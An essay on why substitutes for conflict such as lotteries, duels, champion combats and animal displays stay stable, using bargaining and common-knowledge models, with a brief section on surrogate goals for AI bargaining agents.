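# What Makes Substitutes for Conflict Stable, and What This Means for Surrogate Goals in AI Agents

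## Conflict substitutes and the conditions for their stability

A conflict substitute is a contest or procedure that is less harmful than fighting and whose result the parties treat as settling a dispute they could otherwise fight over. Examples include duels, combat between chosen champions, lawsuits, elections, and the displays by which many animals decide which of two rivals keeps a territory. The conflict that the substitute replaces, called the underlying fight, remains possible. A man who loses a lawsuit can still resort to violence, and a government that loses an election often still commands the army.

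Some substitutes nevertheless hold for generations, while others fail the first time a strong party loses. Political scientists and economists worked out much of the reason while studying why states go to war. AI safety researchers have become interested more recently, because they expect AI agents to bargain with one another on behalf of people and companies. They have proposed ways to make failed bargaining less harmful, some of which closely resemble the older human arrangements.

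### What counts as a substitute

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among the families. The lottery is a minimal substitute for conflict because the draw does not show which family is stronger or which deserves the work. The losing families still have to leave the contract alone.

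Deterrence also prevents fights, but it doesn't resolve the dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for four decades because each feared the other's weapons, but the standoff did not decide which of them would get a disputed city or country. Deterrence also has to be paid for indefinitely, so a state may prefer a single attempt to eliminate the threat, as Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

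In a compromise, the parties choose the terms themselves, without a contest. For example, the United States and France agreed on a price for Louisiana in 1803. Merely venting hostility, by contrast, may involve a contest with a winner, but the result has no bearing on the dispute. Two countries with a disputed border can play football against each other and let the crowds shout, but the match won't settle where the border lies.

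Compromises and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice. A court ruling is a substitute, but litigants who can guess how the judge will rule often settle out of court, which is a compromise based on the ruling they expect. In a substitute, the parties let a result that neither of them controls determine who gets the prize.

### The puzzle of the free lottery

Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. State A wins with probability p, the winner takes what it wants, and both sides bear the costs of fighting whoever wins. Suppose two parties dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each party, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than $30 in a negotiation, but any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than war. More generally,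 if the prize is worth 1 and war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both sides prefer any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b over war. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two sides' costs. Rational parties should therefore always have something to agree on, which leaves open why they sometimes fail to agree.

To reach this result, Fearon assumes that p has a true value, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize finely. The last assumption looks doubtful for some prizes. The Franco-Prussian war of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and a throne can't be divided into shares. Fearon granted that indivisible prizes could in principle explain war between rational states, and he listed them as a third explanation beside private information and the inability to make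 binding commitments. But he found this explanation weak, because states can pay each other money, link one issue to another, take turns, or pick at random among the few possible outcomes. He remarked that doubtless nobody in 1870 thought to propose that the two candidates alternate as king, and that the arrangement would have offended too many conventions to work at home.

Powell took the random choice more seriously. Suppose a territory must go whole to either A or B. War gives it to A with probability p and destroys a fraction d of its value, so A's expected payoff is p(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). If the two states instead agree to draw lots at the same odds, A expects p and B expects 1 − p. A gains pd and B gains (1 − p)d, which add up to d, the value the war would have destroyed. The argument holds however the war is fought, because any war ends in A's favour with some probability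 and at some cost, and a lottery with the same probability and no cost is better for both.

So even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war. On Powell's account, the states lack a way to bind themselves to one. He compares this to a contract dispute, in which the parties will prefer binding arbitration to a trial as long as their chances of winning are roughly the same in both, because arbitration is cheaper. But if the loser can go to court anyway, or simply ignore the award, arbitration offers little. The same reasoning covers states that enjoy gambling, which Fearon's second assumption had excluded, since they too would prefer a lottery with the same odds and none of the destruction of war. Powell concludes that there are two broad rationalist explanations of war, private information and commitment problems, where Fearon had three.

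Powell's classification of indivisibility as a commitment problem builds, as he acknowledges, on a passage in which Fearon had already mentioned random allocation. Other scholars have mostly accepted the classification, or at least made room for it. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2009) keeps indivisibility on its list of reasons why bargaining fails, but concedes in a footnote that a lottery would get around it and that the problem is then making the loser abide by the draw. Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, is still cautious, saying that indivisibilities are "probably best seen as a kind of commitment problem". The classification still matters in practice, because people who blame the indivisible prize will look for side payments, while those who blame commitment will look for ways to make the loser accept the draw.

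Powell counts only who ends up with the territory and how much of it survives. Several scholars he criticises had written about sacred places and ethnic homelands. A people that would think it shameful to toss a coin for a holy city is harmed by the toss itself. Powell's payoffs omit this harm, but it is easy to add.

### The participation condition

Write V for the value of the prize, c for what each side pays to fight, and k for what each side pays to take part in the substitute. Let p be A's chance of winning the fight and q its chance of winning the substitute. If both sides expect the result to stand, A is willing to take part when

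qV − k ≥ pV − c,

and B is willing when

(1 − q)V − k ≥ (1 − p)V − c.

Solving each line for q shows that both sides will take part only if q, the chance of winning under the substitute, differs from p, the chance of winning the fight, by at most (c − k)/V. This is Fearon's bargaining range again, with chances of winning in place of shares of the prize, and narrowed by the cost of the substitute.

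In his example, the prize is 100, a fight costs each side 20, and the odds are even, so the fight is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side. If we add a coin toss that costs each side 2 to arrange, the toss is worth 50 − 2 = 48. A side's odds can be lower in the toss than in the fight by up to (20 − 2)/100, or 18 percentage points, so both would still take part if the coin favoured one of them by as much as 68 to 32.

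A substitute can thus be somewhat unfair and still attract both sides, but its odds must take their relative strength into account. If A would win the fight four times in five, fighting is worth 60 to A and a fair coin toss only 48, so A will want at least a 62 percent chance of winning. Procedures that treat the parties as equals therefore have trouble attracting a much stronger party. The permitted difference between the substitute's odds and the fight's odds also shrinks as the prize grows. With a prize of 1,000 and the same costs, it is under two percentage points, so substitutes for large disputes must match the odds of the fight closely, unless the cost of fighting rises with the stakes, as it may well do in war. For people who find the coin toss shameful, k is large, and once k exceeds c, no odds will satisfy both sides.

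This assumes that the parties agree about p, but they may not. If each side has its own estimate of its chances of winning the fight, some value of q can satisfy both only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1 + 2(c − k)/V, which is 1.36 in the example. Two parties who are each 65 percent sure of victory can still find a lottery they both prefer to fighting, but two who are each 75 percent sure cannot. In the extreme case that Fearon describes, each side is certain that it will win and so values the war at $80, and no division or lottery will satisfy both.

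Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, raise the same difficulty for the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to hold firm while the other gives way and both suffer badly if neither does. In their version, a player who holds firm against one who gives way gets 5, and the other gets 1. Tossing a fair coin to decide who holds firm is worth 3 to each, so a player who expects to get 5 without the toss would give up 2 by agreeing to it. If both expect to get 5, neither will agree. Players also have a reason to claim they expect 5 even if they don't, so asking them what they expect does not help much. Powell could set the problem aside because he assumes complete information, under which both sides assign the same odds to the war, but many real disputants lack complete information.

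### The compliance condition

Suppose the toss takes place and A loses. The 2 that A paid to take part is gone in any case. If A accepts the result, it gets nothing further. If it fights, it has some chance r of taking the prize, pays c, and then suffers sanctions S. These include every penalty for defecting, whoever imposes it: a court's fine, an ally's withdrawal, the anger of A's own public, the loss of later deals with parties who heard what happened. A gains nothing by fighting when

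rV − c − S ≤ 0.

In the example, the toss does not change anyone's strength, so r is one half and the loser can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Deterring it takes sanctions of at least 30. This equals the value of fighting before the toss, because a party that loses the toss but none of its strength can still get everything it could have got by fighting at the outset. A free lottery therefore enforces itself only between parties that would not have gained by fighting in the first place.

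Both sides can foresee this, and if each expects the loser to fight, the toss decides nothing. They would spend 2 each on the toss and then fight at even odds, which leaves each with 28 even before any sanctions, compared with 30 from fighting at once. This explains the puzzle of the free lottery. The two sides don't hold the toss because they can't trust its result, although it would be worth 48 to each if they could.

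The parties may be unsure whether the loser will fight, perhaps because they cannot tell how severe the sanctions will be. Let x be the chance that the loser fights. Leaving aside the sanctions themselves, the toss is worth 48 − 20x to each side, which is more than 30 as long as x is below 0.9. A substitute that uses few resources is therefore worth trying even if it will very probably fail. This means that historical agreements to hold a duel of champions or a plebiscite are poor evidence that either party expected the result to hold.

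An even split of the same prize, by contrast, needs no sanctions, because each side holds 50 and could expect only 30 from a fight. Jackson and Morelli describe agreements of this kind as self-enforcing, since each state already has more than it could expect from a war. The coin toss also gives each side 50 on average, but it leaves the loser with nothing, far below Fearon's range of $31 to $69. If the prize is divisible, the parties can reduce this problem by tossing for the larger part of it, since a loser who keeps 35 will not fight for an expected 30. Otherwise, stability depends entirely on r, c and S.

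The stronger party also needs more restraint to accept a loss. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning the fight, and the lottery copies those odds. When B loses the lottery, it would gain nothing by fighting (20 − 20 = 0), so it needs no restraint. When A loses, which happens one time in five, it would gain 60 by fighting (80 − 20 = 60). An arrangement can therefore run smoothly for a long time while the stronger party keeps winning, without anyone learning whether it could survive that party's loss.

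Whether the loser of the toss gives in depends heavily on who bears the losses from fighting. Under Powell's payoffs, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so only the winner bears the loss. With the prize again worth 1, a loser of the toss who fights expects r(1 − d). However destructive the war, that is never below the zero it gets by giving in, so without sanctions it always has a reason to fight. Under Fearon's payoffs, the defeated side bears a loss too, and a destructive enough war can deter the loser of the toss even without sanctions; in the example, c would have to reach 50. The difference is easy to miss because the two versions can give identical numbers before the toss (a d of 0.4 makes the even fight worth 30 in Powell's terms as well). Fearon's version seems more realistic for most wars, since people die on the defeated side too, though a leader who expects only others to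 die may reason more like the loser in Powell's.

The value of r can also differ from p. A contest that reveals strength may convince the loser that it would lose the fight as well, and in the example sanctions are unnecessary if r is 0.2 or less. Handing over the prize can shift power towards the winner, which lowers r but may also tempt the winner to ask for more.

### Four forms of defection

A party can defect from a substitute by refusing to take part, by cheating within it, by rejecting the result after losing, or by taking more than the substitute awarded after winning. The participation condition deals with refusal, and the compliance condition deals with losers who reject the result. Cheating changes q. If B suspects that A has weighted the coin to give itself more than a 68 percent chance of winning, B does better to fight, whether or not the suspicion is true.

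The compliance condition as it stands protects only the winner, so it is easy to overlook the danger that the winner will take more than it won. The Munich Agreement of 1938 shows this danger, although it was a concession rather than a contest. Germany received the Sudetenland and within six months occupied most of what was left of the Czech lands. Jackson and Morelli treat it as a clear case of a commitment problem, in which the side that hands something over cannot trust the other not to demand more or attack. The prospect of such behaviour also makes the loser less likely to comply. If the loser of the coin toss expects the winner to seize another 40, accepting defeat is worth −40 instead of zero, and a sanction of 30 will not stop the loser from fighting.

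### Surrogate goals and the human precedents

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI agent by its principal, the person or institution it acts for, so that threats target something the principal does not care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves a market. If Bob's agent minds just as much when Alice burns $100, she can threaten to do that instead. Her chance of getting her way stays the same, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed. Baumann, who first published the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), doubted that people could deliberately change their own goals like this, though he allowed that the fury over burnt flags and holy books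 might be something of the kind. Human precedents may bear on the proposal because it has to meet similar conditions. Alice must find the harmless threat at least as useful as the harmful one, and the agent must keep yielding to it just as often, although nothing real is at stake. In a 2026 research agenda, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, names two precedents, single combat and "counting coup", the custom by which Plains Indian warriors won honour for touching an enemy in battle, but warns of important differences. A surrogate goal is not itself a conflict substitute, since burning the money does not decide who gets the market. The same agenda also describes a conflict substitute in which AI agents whose bargaining has failed run a simulated war and honour its outcome.

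## Common knowledge of the rules

The participation and compliance conditions assume that both parties have the same procedure in mind. But A might think the coin toss settles the dispute while B thinks it only suggests a settlement. B could then lose and fight without regarding this as defection. The arrangement can fail even if both think the toss is final, because A may doubt that B thinks so and prepare for a fight, and B may notice the preparations.

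### Mutual and common knowledge

If each party knows the rules, the rules are mutual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that only she knows. If one student then says aloud that the instructor will be late, nobody learns anything new about the instructor. But the fact becomes common knowledge, because each student now knows that the others know, that they know she knows, and so on without end.

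A fact is mutual knowledge at level 1 if everyone knows it, and at level m + 1 if everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge at level m. It is common knowledge if it is mutual knowledge at every level.

No one can think through infinitely many levels, so the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), looked for a finite set of conditions that would generate them. His solution starts from a public state of affairs, such as a herald's proclamation in front of two armies. The proclaimed rules are common knowledge if everyone has reason to believe that the proclamation took place, if the proclamation gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it took place, and if it indicates to everyone what the rules are. Lewis also assumed that people share their standards of reasoning and background information. Otherwise, one army might interpret the proclamation as a binding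 promise while the other interprets it as a boast. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because something can be common knowledge in this sense and still be false.

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge differently. He considered all the ways the world might be and, for each agent, grouped together those that the agent cannot tell apart. A chain of steps leads from the actual world to one that A cannot distinguish from it, then to one that B cannot distinguish from that, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every world that such chains can reach. The rules are therefore not common knowledge if any chain, however long, leads to a world with different rules.

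Aumann used this definition to prove a theorem that bears on the participation condition. Two parties who are each 75 percent sure of winning a fight may find no lottery that suits them both. The theorem rules out this disagreement if they began with the same prior probabilities and their present estimates are common knowledge. Knowing each other's estimates is not enough. Rival governments rarely begin with the same priors, and they have reasons to exaggerate their confidence, so the theorem gives limited assurance that their estimates will agree.

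### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that a long chain of confirmations can fall far short of common knowledge. Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose whether to stay or go. On an ordinary day both should stay, and on a good day both should go. Suppose each gets 10 if both choose the right action and nothing if both choose the wrong one. If only one goes, she loses 20 and the other gets nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets the chance of an ordinary day at 0.51 and a good day at 0.49.

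Only Lizzi learns which kind of day it is. On a good day, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, Joanna's computer sends back a confirmation, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer has sent and chooses an action.

On an ordinary day Lizzi stays. Joanna's screen shows zero if the day is ordinary, which has probability 0.51, or if the day is good and the first message was lost, which has probability 0.49ε. The first case is much more likely, so Joanna also stays when she sees zero.

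If Lizzi's screen shows one, she knows that the day is good, but she has received no confirmation. Either her message was lost, with probability ε, or Joanna's confirmation was, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that it was her own message is therefore 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half, and in that case Joanna's screen shows zero and Joanna stays. If ε is 1 percent, going is worth at most 10 × 0.4975 − 20 × 0.5025, or about −5, while staying is worth 0, so Lizzi stays. If Joanna's screen shows one, she knows that the day is good and that Lizzi knows it, but she cannot tell whether her confirmation or Lizzi's next message was lost. By the same calculation, she stays too. The argument repeats for every higher number, so both players stay even though, with ε at 1 percent, their computers exchange about a hundred messages on an average good day.

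The result depends on how much a player loses by acting alone. If the loss were 5 instead of 20, Lizzi's gamble could be worth about 2.5, and the argument would stop there. Arranging a coin toss is a similarly mild gamble if it loses 2 and could save each side 18. A king who sends his army home before a combat of champions risks much more, because an enemy that kept its army could then take everything.

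Most people don't believe the players would stay after so many messages. Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine a player who sees the number 17 on the screen and still refuses to go. Lederman (2017) discusses an older version of the problem in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*. Two generals on separate hilltops can defeat an enemy only by attacking together, and they can communicate only by messengers who may not get through. Lederman imagines the generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages were too few.

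Lederman attributes the generals' failure to coordinate to the models' implicit assumption that they have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Rationality here means that neither would attack without believing that the other will. If the generals believe this of each other only up to some finite level, however high, the proof fails, and Lederman constructs models in which two rational generals attack after a finite number of messages. A general can reason that any sensible person would attack after receiving three messages, and that he should therefore attack as well. People do seem to think this way. But Lederman accepts that generals who did have common knowledge of their rationality could not coordinate like this.

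### What people treat as common knowledge

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues tested whether people care about these distinctions in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). They ran four experiments with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers who could each work alone for a small, certain profit, or make hot dogs and buns together for a larger profit that they earned only if both chose to work together. In the first condition, a player learned that conditions were good but not whether the partner knew. In the second, the player also knew that the partner knew, and in the third, that the partner knew that the player knew. In the fourth, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone.

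In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Kyle Thomas said that about 15 percent of participants tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives about 10 percent, just under half and about 90 percent. A 2019 replication found a much weaker effect, with 39, 43, 55 and 70 percent choosing to work together across the four conditions, though FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* records it as successful. The replication kept 247 participants and excluded 345, so its percentages should also be treated with some caution, but in both studies a public announcement helped more than any private message.

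Participants in these experiments were told what their partners knew. People do worse when they have to work this out themselves. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), 680 people played an online game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. They may meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00, and must otherwise go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should then also go to the office, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go to the office for that reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier time.

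The stakes made caution sensible. For players fully confident of their choice, meeting in the canteen cost one cent, both going to their offices cost two, and missing each other cost $9.21. Two players who always went to their offices would each have kept $9.80 of their $10. Most people went to the canteen whenever they arrived well before 8:50, and the average player kept $2.36. Only 46 of 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. Lederman's generals coordinate because they don't worry about remote doubts, but these players lost most of their money by ignoring their doubts.

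De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, studied how people judge whether something is common knowledge. In one study, participants watched videos of two security guards who saw a coffee spill. 89.5 percent of participants agreed that the guards could have beliefs about each other's beliefs nested eighteen levels deep when the guards stood in full view of each other, compared with 17.5 percent when each guard watched from a hiding place. People evidently reason much as Lewis proposed, from a public event to what everybody must know, though some draw the same conclusion without a public event.

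A public ceremony is therefore a good way to establish the rules of a conflict substitute. Parties who exchange only private assurances may feel just as certain about the rules but be wrong.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

Enemies at war often cannot hold a ceremony, or even talk. The economist Thomas Schelling asked how they still manage to observe limits in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He compared their problem to that of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each tries to think of a meeting place so obvious that both will be sure it is obvious to both.

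His best-known example is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use against each other. They could have adopted a more refined rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made more sense than a complete ban, but each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess could have ruined the chance of any limit. Both sides could arrive at "no gas" separately because it was so simple.

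A simple limit also makes violations obvious. If gas is banned completely, a single gas shell breaks the rule, and both sides know it. If some gas is allowed, they would argue about whether the shell exceeded the permitted quantity or hit a forbidden target. Once a complete ban is broken, there is no equally obvious place to stop, so both sides have a reason not to fire the first shell.

### Firearms on the India–China border

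India and China fought a war over their Himalayan border in 1962 and have never agreed where it runs. Their later agreements contain some vague limits and some clear ones. The 1993 agreement, as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits them to reducing troops and rules out exercises of "specified levels" in "mutually identified zones", but leaves the levels and zones to further talks. Article VI of the 1996 agreement is much clearer. It forbids either side to open fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, which separates the two armies.

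The stated purpose of Article VI, in the text that Rediff printed in 1996, is to prevent "dangerous military activities", not to set rules for fighting without guns, and it bans blasting and hunting along with gunfire. Article I forbids either army to use its military capability against the other, so a soldier who attacks with a club also breaks the agreement, as Firstpost, an Indian news site, argued in 2020. The custom that patrols may shove and throw stones as long as nobody shoots developed through practice. It doesn't depend much on where the line runs, because both sides can recognise a gunshot.

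On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones and clubs. Twenty Indian soldiers died. China acknowledged four deaths, but other estimates of its losses are far higher. When a critic asked why the Indian soldiers had gone unarmed, India's foreign minister replied that they had carried firearms but followed the long-standing practice of not using them in face-offs.

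The rule then weakened. Indian newspapers soon reported that the army would let commanders order fire in extraordinary circumstances. On 7 September, soldiers fired shots in a confrontation on the line, ending what both countries had regarded as 45 years without gunfire. Each government blamed the other, and neither claimed a right to shoot, which suggests that both still recognised the rule. In December 2022 the two armies clashed again at Yangtse, in the eastern part of the border, with nail-studded clubs rather than guns, and dozens of men were hurt. An agreement in October 2024 aimed to restore the pre-2020 patrols.

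Under Article XII, as recorded in the Peace Agreements Database, the 1996 agreement lasts until six months after either side gives written notice. Neither government gave notice after Galwan, so the ban formally remained in force. But India's exception moves the ban towards "some gas", because Chinese officers have to guess what an Indian commander will consider extraordinary.

The border gives Schelling's argument some support. The vaguer promises to reduce forces did not prevent the deployment of tens of thousands of extra troops after Galwan, while troops mostly obeyed the ban on shooting. But two nuclear-armed states have strong reasons to avoid gunfire, and might have avoided it without any treaty.

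The ban also covers few of the rules a conflict substitute needs. Soldiers know they may not shoot, but no rule determines which side has won a brawl, or whether the winners may patrol the ridge afterwards. The same patrols can therefore fight again the following year. For a contest to settle the dispute, the parties need common knowledge of what is allowed, who has won, and what the winner gets.

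### The Battle of the Champions

In about 546 BC, Sparta and Argos agreed on the form of a contest and its prize, then fought a battle over who had won. According to Herodotus (1.82), both cities claimed the district of Thyrea, and each chose 300 men to fight for it. The rest of both armies went home so that neither would be tempted to step in if its champions were losing.

By nightfall three men were still alive, two Argives and a Spartan called Othryades. The two Argives believed they had won and ran to Argos with the news. Othryades stripped the Argive dead, carried their weapons to his own camp and stayed at his post. When the armies returned the next day, the Argives claimed victory because more of their men had survived. The Spartans claimed it because their man had held the field while the two Argives ran away. The quarrel grew into a full battle, which Sparta won after heavy losses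 on both sides.

Each claim rested on a reasonable test. Counting survivors is natural when the numbers start equal, and Greek armies ordinarily treated holding the battlefield as the mark of victory. The two tests would have agreed in nearly every other outcome, which may be why nobody had chosen between them beforehand. Each city could have believed, like the colleagues on their way to the canteen, that the other understood the rules as it did. Or one city may have known it had lost and used the unclear rules as a pretext, in which case better rules would only have removed the excuse. Herodotus wrote about a century later, and his story fits either explanation.

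Sending the armies home made it harder to cheat, but it also removed almost everyone who could have watched the end of the fight. *Trials by combat, tournaments, and duels* (2013), a chapter in a history of wargames, reports that organisers of such combats usually wanted as many spectators as possible. It also reports that the parties mostly broke the terms anyway and began or resumed hostilities, so an audience does not guarantee that the terms will be kept.

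Thucydides reports that in 420 BC the Argives asked Sparta for a treaty that would let either city propose another battle for the same land. They referred to the earlier battle, in which both cities had claimed victory. The terms he gives forbid pursuit across the border but include no way of deciding who won. The treaty never took effect.

### Duels and their codes

Small communities have often settled all three matters without writing anything down. Works in Progress' *Why we duel* (2022) describes a dispute in southeastern Australia in 1844 over a young man who wanted to marry a woman from another tribe against her family's wishes. More than a hundred people gathered to watch six of her relatives throw spears, clubs and boomerangs at him. He had only a shield, and when a club broke it he was given another. He avoided every weapon, the crowd cheered, and he left with his bride. Among the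 Kamano of New Guinea, everyone present knew that the man who drew first blood won, and they could all see the blood. The loser normally gave up the land or whatever else the two men were fighting over.

European gentlemen duelled chiefly to protect their reputations. They often had to deal with strangers, and they put their customs into print. Delegates from five Irish counties drew up a code at Clonmel in 1777 and advised gentlemen to keep a copy in their pistol cases, so that nobody could plead ignorance. The challenged man chose the ground, and the challenger chose the distance. Each man brought a second, a friend who represented him. The seconds settled the time and the terms of firing, and loaded the pistols in each other's presence. A misfire counted as a shot. The code specified how many shots the men had to exchange before an apology would do, depending on the insult. Any wound bad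 enough to make the hand shake ended the duel for that day.

The dueling code specifies when a duel is over, but not who won. By custom, the end of the duel also ended the quarrel, regardless of who had been hit. Two men who would never have agreed on who won could still agree that each had fired twice. This works for an insult, because both men can be satisfied, but not for a dispute over a field, where the outcome has to determine who gets the land.

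Other codes followed in France and the United States, so a duellist could not be sure that his opponent had read the same one. The seconds dealt with this by negotiating terms for each meeting, often in writing, and by watching the same exchange of shots. Disputes still arose. When Andrew Jackson, the future American president, fought Charles Dickinson in 1806, Dickinson fired first and hit him. Jackson's pistol stopped at half-cock when he pulled the trigger, so he cocked it again, took aim and killed Dickinson. Jackson's accusers held that he had no right to the second pull. They would have been right under the Irish code, which counted such a failure as a shot, but that code was not binding on Jackson and Dickinson, who were both from Tennessee.

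## Why losers accept the result

Clear rules let everyone see who has lost, but they don't make the loser give up the prize. In the example where the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 20 by fighting, the loser of a coin toss can still expect 30 from a fight. It may accept the result anyway if the contest has shown that it would probably lose a fight too, if it expects to win another time, or if it thinks the procedure was fair. A contest that reveals strength lowers r, the loser's chance of winning a fight. Expecting to win later and thinking the procedure was fair don't affect r, but they add to S, the loss from defecting.

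### Contests that reveal strength

Suppose the stronger side would win a fight four times in five, but neither side knows which of them is stronger, so each gives itself an even chance. If the stronger side always wins the contest, the loser learns that it is weaker and that its chance in a fight is only 0.2. Fighting is now worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to the loser, so it has no reason to fight, even without sanctions.

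Most contests are less accurate than this. If the stronger side wins the contest with probability a, the loser's chance of winning a fight is 0.2a + 0.8(1 − a), and deterring the loser takes sanctions of 60(1 − a). A coin toss (a = 0.5) needs sanctions of 30, while a contest that the stronger side wins three times in four needs 15. A less accurate contest can work without sanctions if the fight would be more one-sided. For example, when the stronger side would win 95 percent of fights, a contest that it wins 84 percent of the time needs no sanctions.

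The contest also has to test whatever would decide the fight it replaces. When two stags push against each other with their antlers, they test the same muscles they would use to kill. An army whose champion loses a single combat, however, learns little about how its thousands of other soldiers would do in a battle.

Many animals settle disputes over mates and territory by roaring, pushing or circling each other, and seldom do serious harm. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price explained this restraint by the threat of retaliation. An animal that begins with harmless displays, and fights dangerously only if its opponent does, can do better than one that attacks at once. The zoologist Geoff Parker was already drafting a paper on the same problem. As he recalls in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Maynard Smith and Price had assumed that the contestants were equal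 in every respect, but when he had watched male dung flies fight over females, one male was usually larger or already had the female.

In Parker (1974), an animal decides whether to stay or leave by comparing how much each contestant values the prize and how well each can fight. Leimar and McNamara (2023) describe in *Game theory in biology* how this changed the explanation of restraint. On Parker's account, pushing and display evolved as ways of finding out who would win a dangerous fight. Dangerous fights should then happen mainly between animals so evenly matched that a display can't show which would win.

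Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled this process in 1983 as the sequential assessment game. In each round of a contest, both animals get a rough impression of their relative strength, and each keeps a running average of its impressions. One bad round may be a fluke, so an animal gives up early only if the impression is very bad. The average becomes more reliable over more rounds, so a smaller disadvantage is enough to make the weaker animal leave. The model predicts that well-matched animals will have the longest contests. It also predicts that animals with several kinds of behaviour to choose from will begin with easy, safe displays that reveal little and move on to more tiring or dangerous ones that reveal more. Contests between males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala* broadly follow this pattern, as do those of red deer, which roar, then walk in parallel, then lock antlers.

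Some animals, perhaps including damselflies, don't assess their opponents before giving way. American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* describes a study of damselflies in which the weaker male gave way in more than 90 percent of contests, but evenly matched males did not fight for longer. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, contrast mutual assessment with self-assessment, in which each animal continues until it has endured as much as it is willing to. Stronger animals can usually endure more, so the weaker one still tends to leave first. But the loser has learned only that it is tired, so it may come back when it has rested.

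An animal that knows it is weaker will still fight if it has nothing to save by giving way. Only one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit the colony, and rival queens fight to the death even though they are probably relatives. Leimar and McNamara conclude that dangerous fighting evolves when the present prize is large compared with the reproduction a loser could still expect. A queen who backs down has no future to protect, so c in the compliance condition is close to zero, and even a small chance of winning is worth taking.

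Elections can also provide evidence of military strength. *Voting as a Credible Threat* (2006), by John Londregan and Andrea Vindigni, treats a vote as information about how a civil war would go. People who turn out for a party may also be willing to fight for it, so the count gives both sides an estimate of the forces they would face. After a heavy defeat at the polls, an overconfident faction might lower its estimate of its chances in a war enough to keep the peace. But voting is much easier and safer than fighting, and a general's vote counts the same as a farmer's. The count therefore gives a party with few voters but most of the guns little reason to give way.

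### Owner wins

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker 1976) shows that, in theory, a convention unrelated to strength can settle a contest. Suppose whoever reached a territory first will always fight for it, and an intruder has an even chance of winning. If the territory is worth V and fighting costs the intruder c, attacking gains it V/2 − c on average, so it does better to leave when c is more than half of V. This is the compliance condition with no sanctions. When c is 20, the convention works only for prizes worth 40 or less.

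Nick Davies seemed to have found such a convention among speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in the summer of 1976. The males perched in patches of sunlight and waited for females. When another male flew into an occupied patch, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds, and then the intruder left. Davies netted an owner, waited until a newcomer had settled in the patch, and released the first male again. The newcomer won every time, even if it had held the patch for only a minute or two and the first male had held it for hours (interview with Davies in Sridhar 2018, *Revisiting Davies 1978*).

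Davies had expected the original owners to win, as he thought birds would. To check whether captivity had weakened the owners, he released some onto empty patches, which they quickly took back. In about five cases, he managed to slip a second male onto an occupied patch without the owner noticing. When the two males met, each apparently behaved as the owner, and they fought much more fiercely than usual.

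Later studies did not support the convention. According to Leimar and McNamara, when speckled wood males left their patches and others moved in, the earlier owners typically won them back in aerial contests. One suggestion was that the warmer butterfly won, since males warmed up in the sunlight and cooled down in Davies's net. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ran experiments on two populations and rejected both this idea and the convention. Their results suggested that the more aggressive males end up as owners and that winning makes them more likely to win again. They concluded that "truly arbitrary contest settlement may be rare or non-existent in the wild".

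In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of birds from their territories and released them after other pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to defeat the returning pair. This result fits better with birds coming to value a territory as they get to know it than with a fixed rule that owners win, because under that rule the length of the replacements' stay would make no difference.

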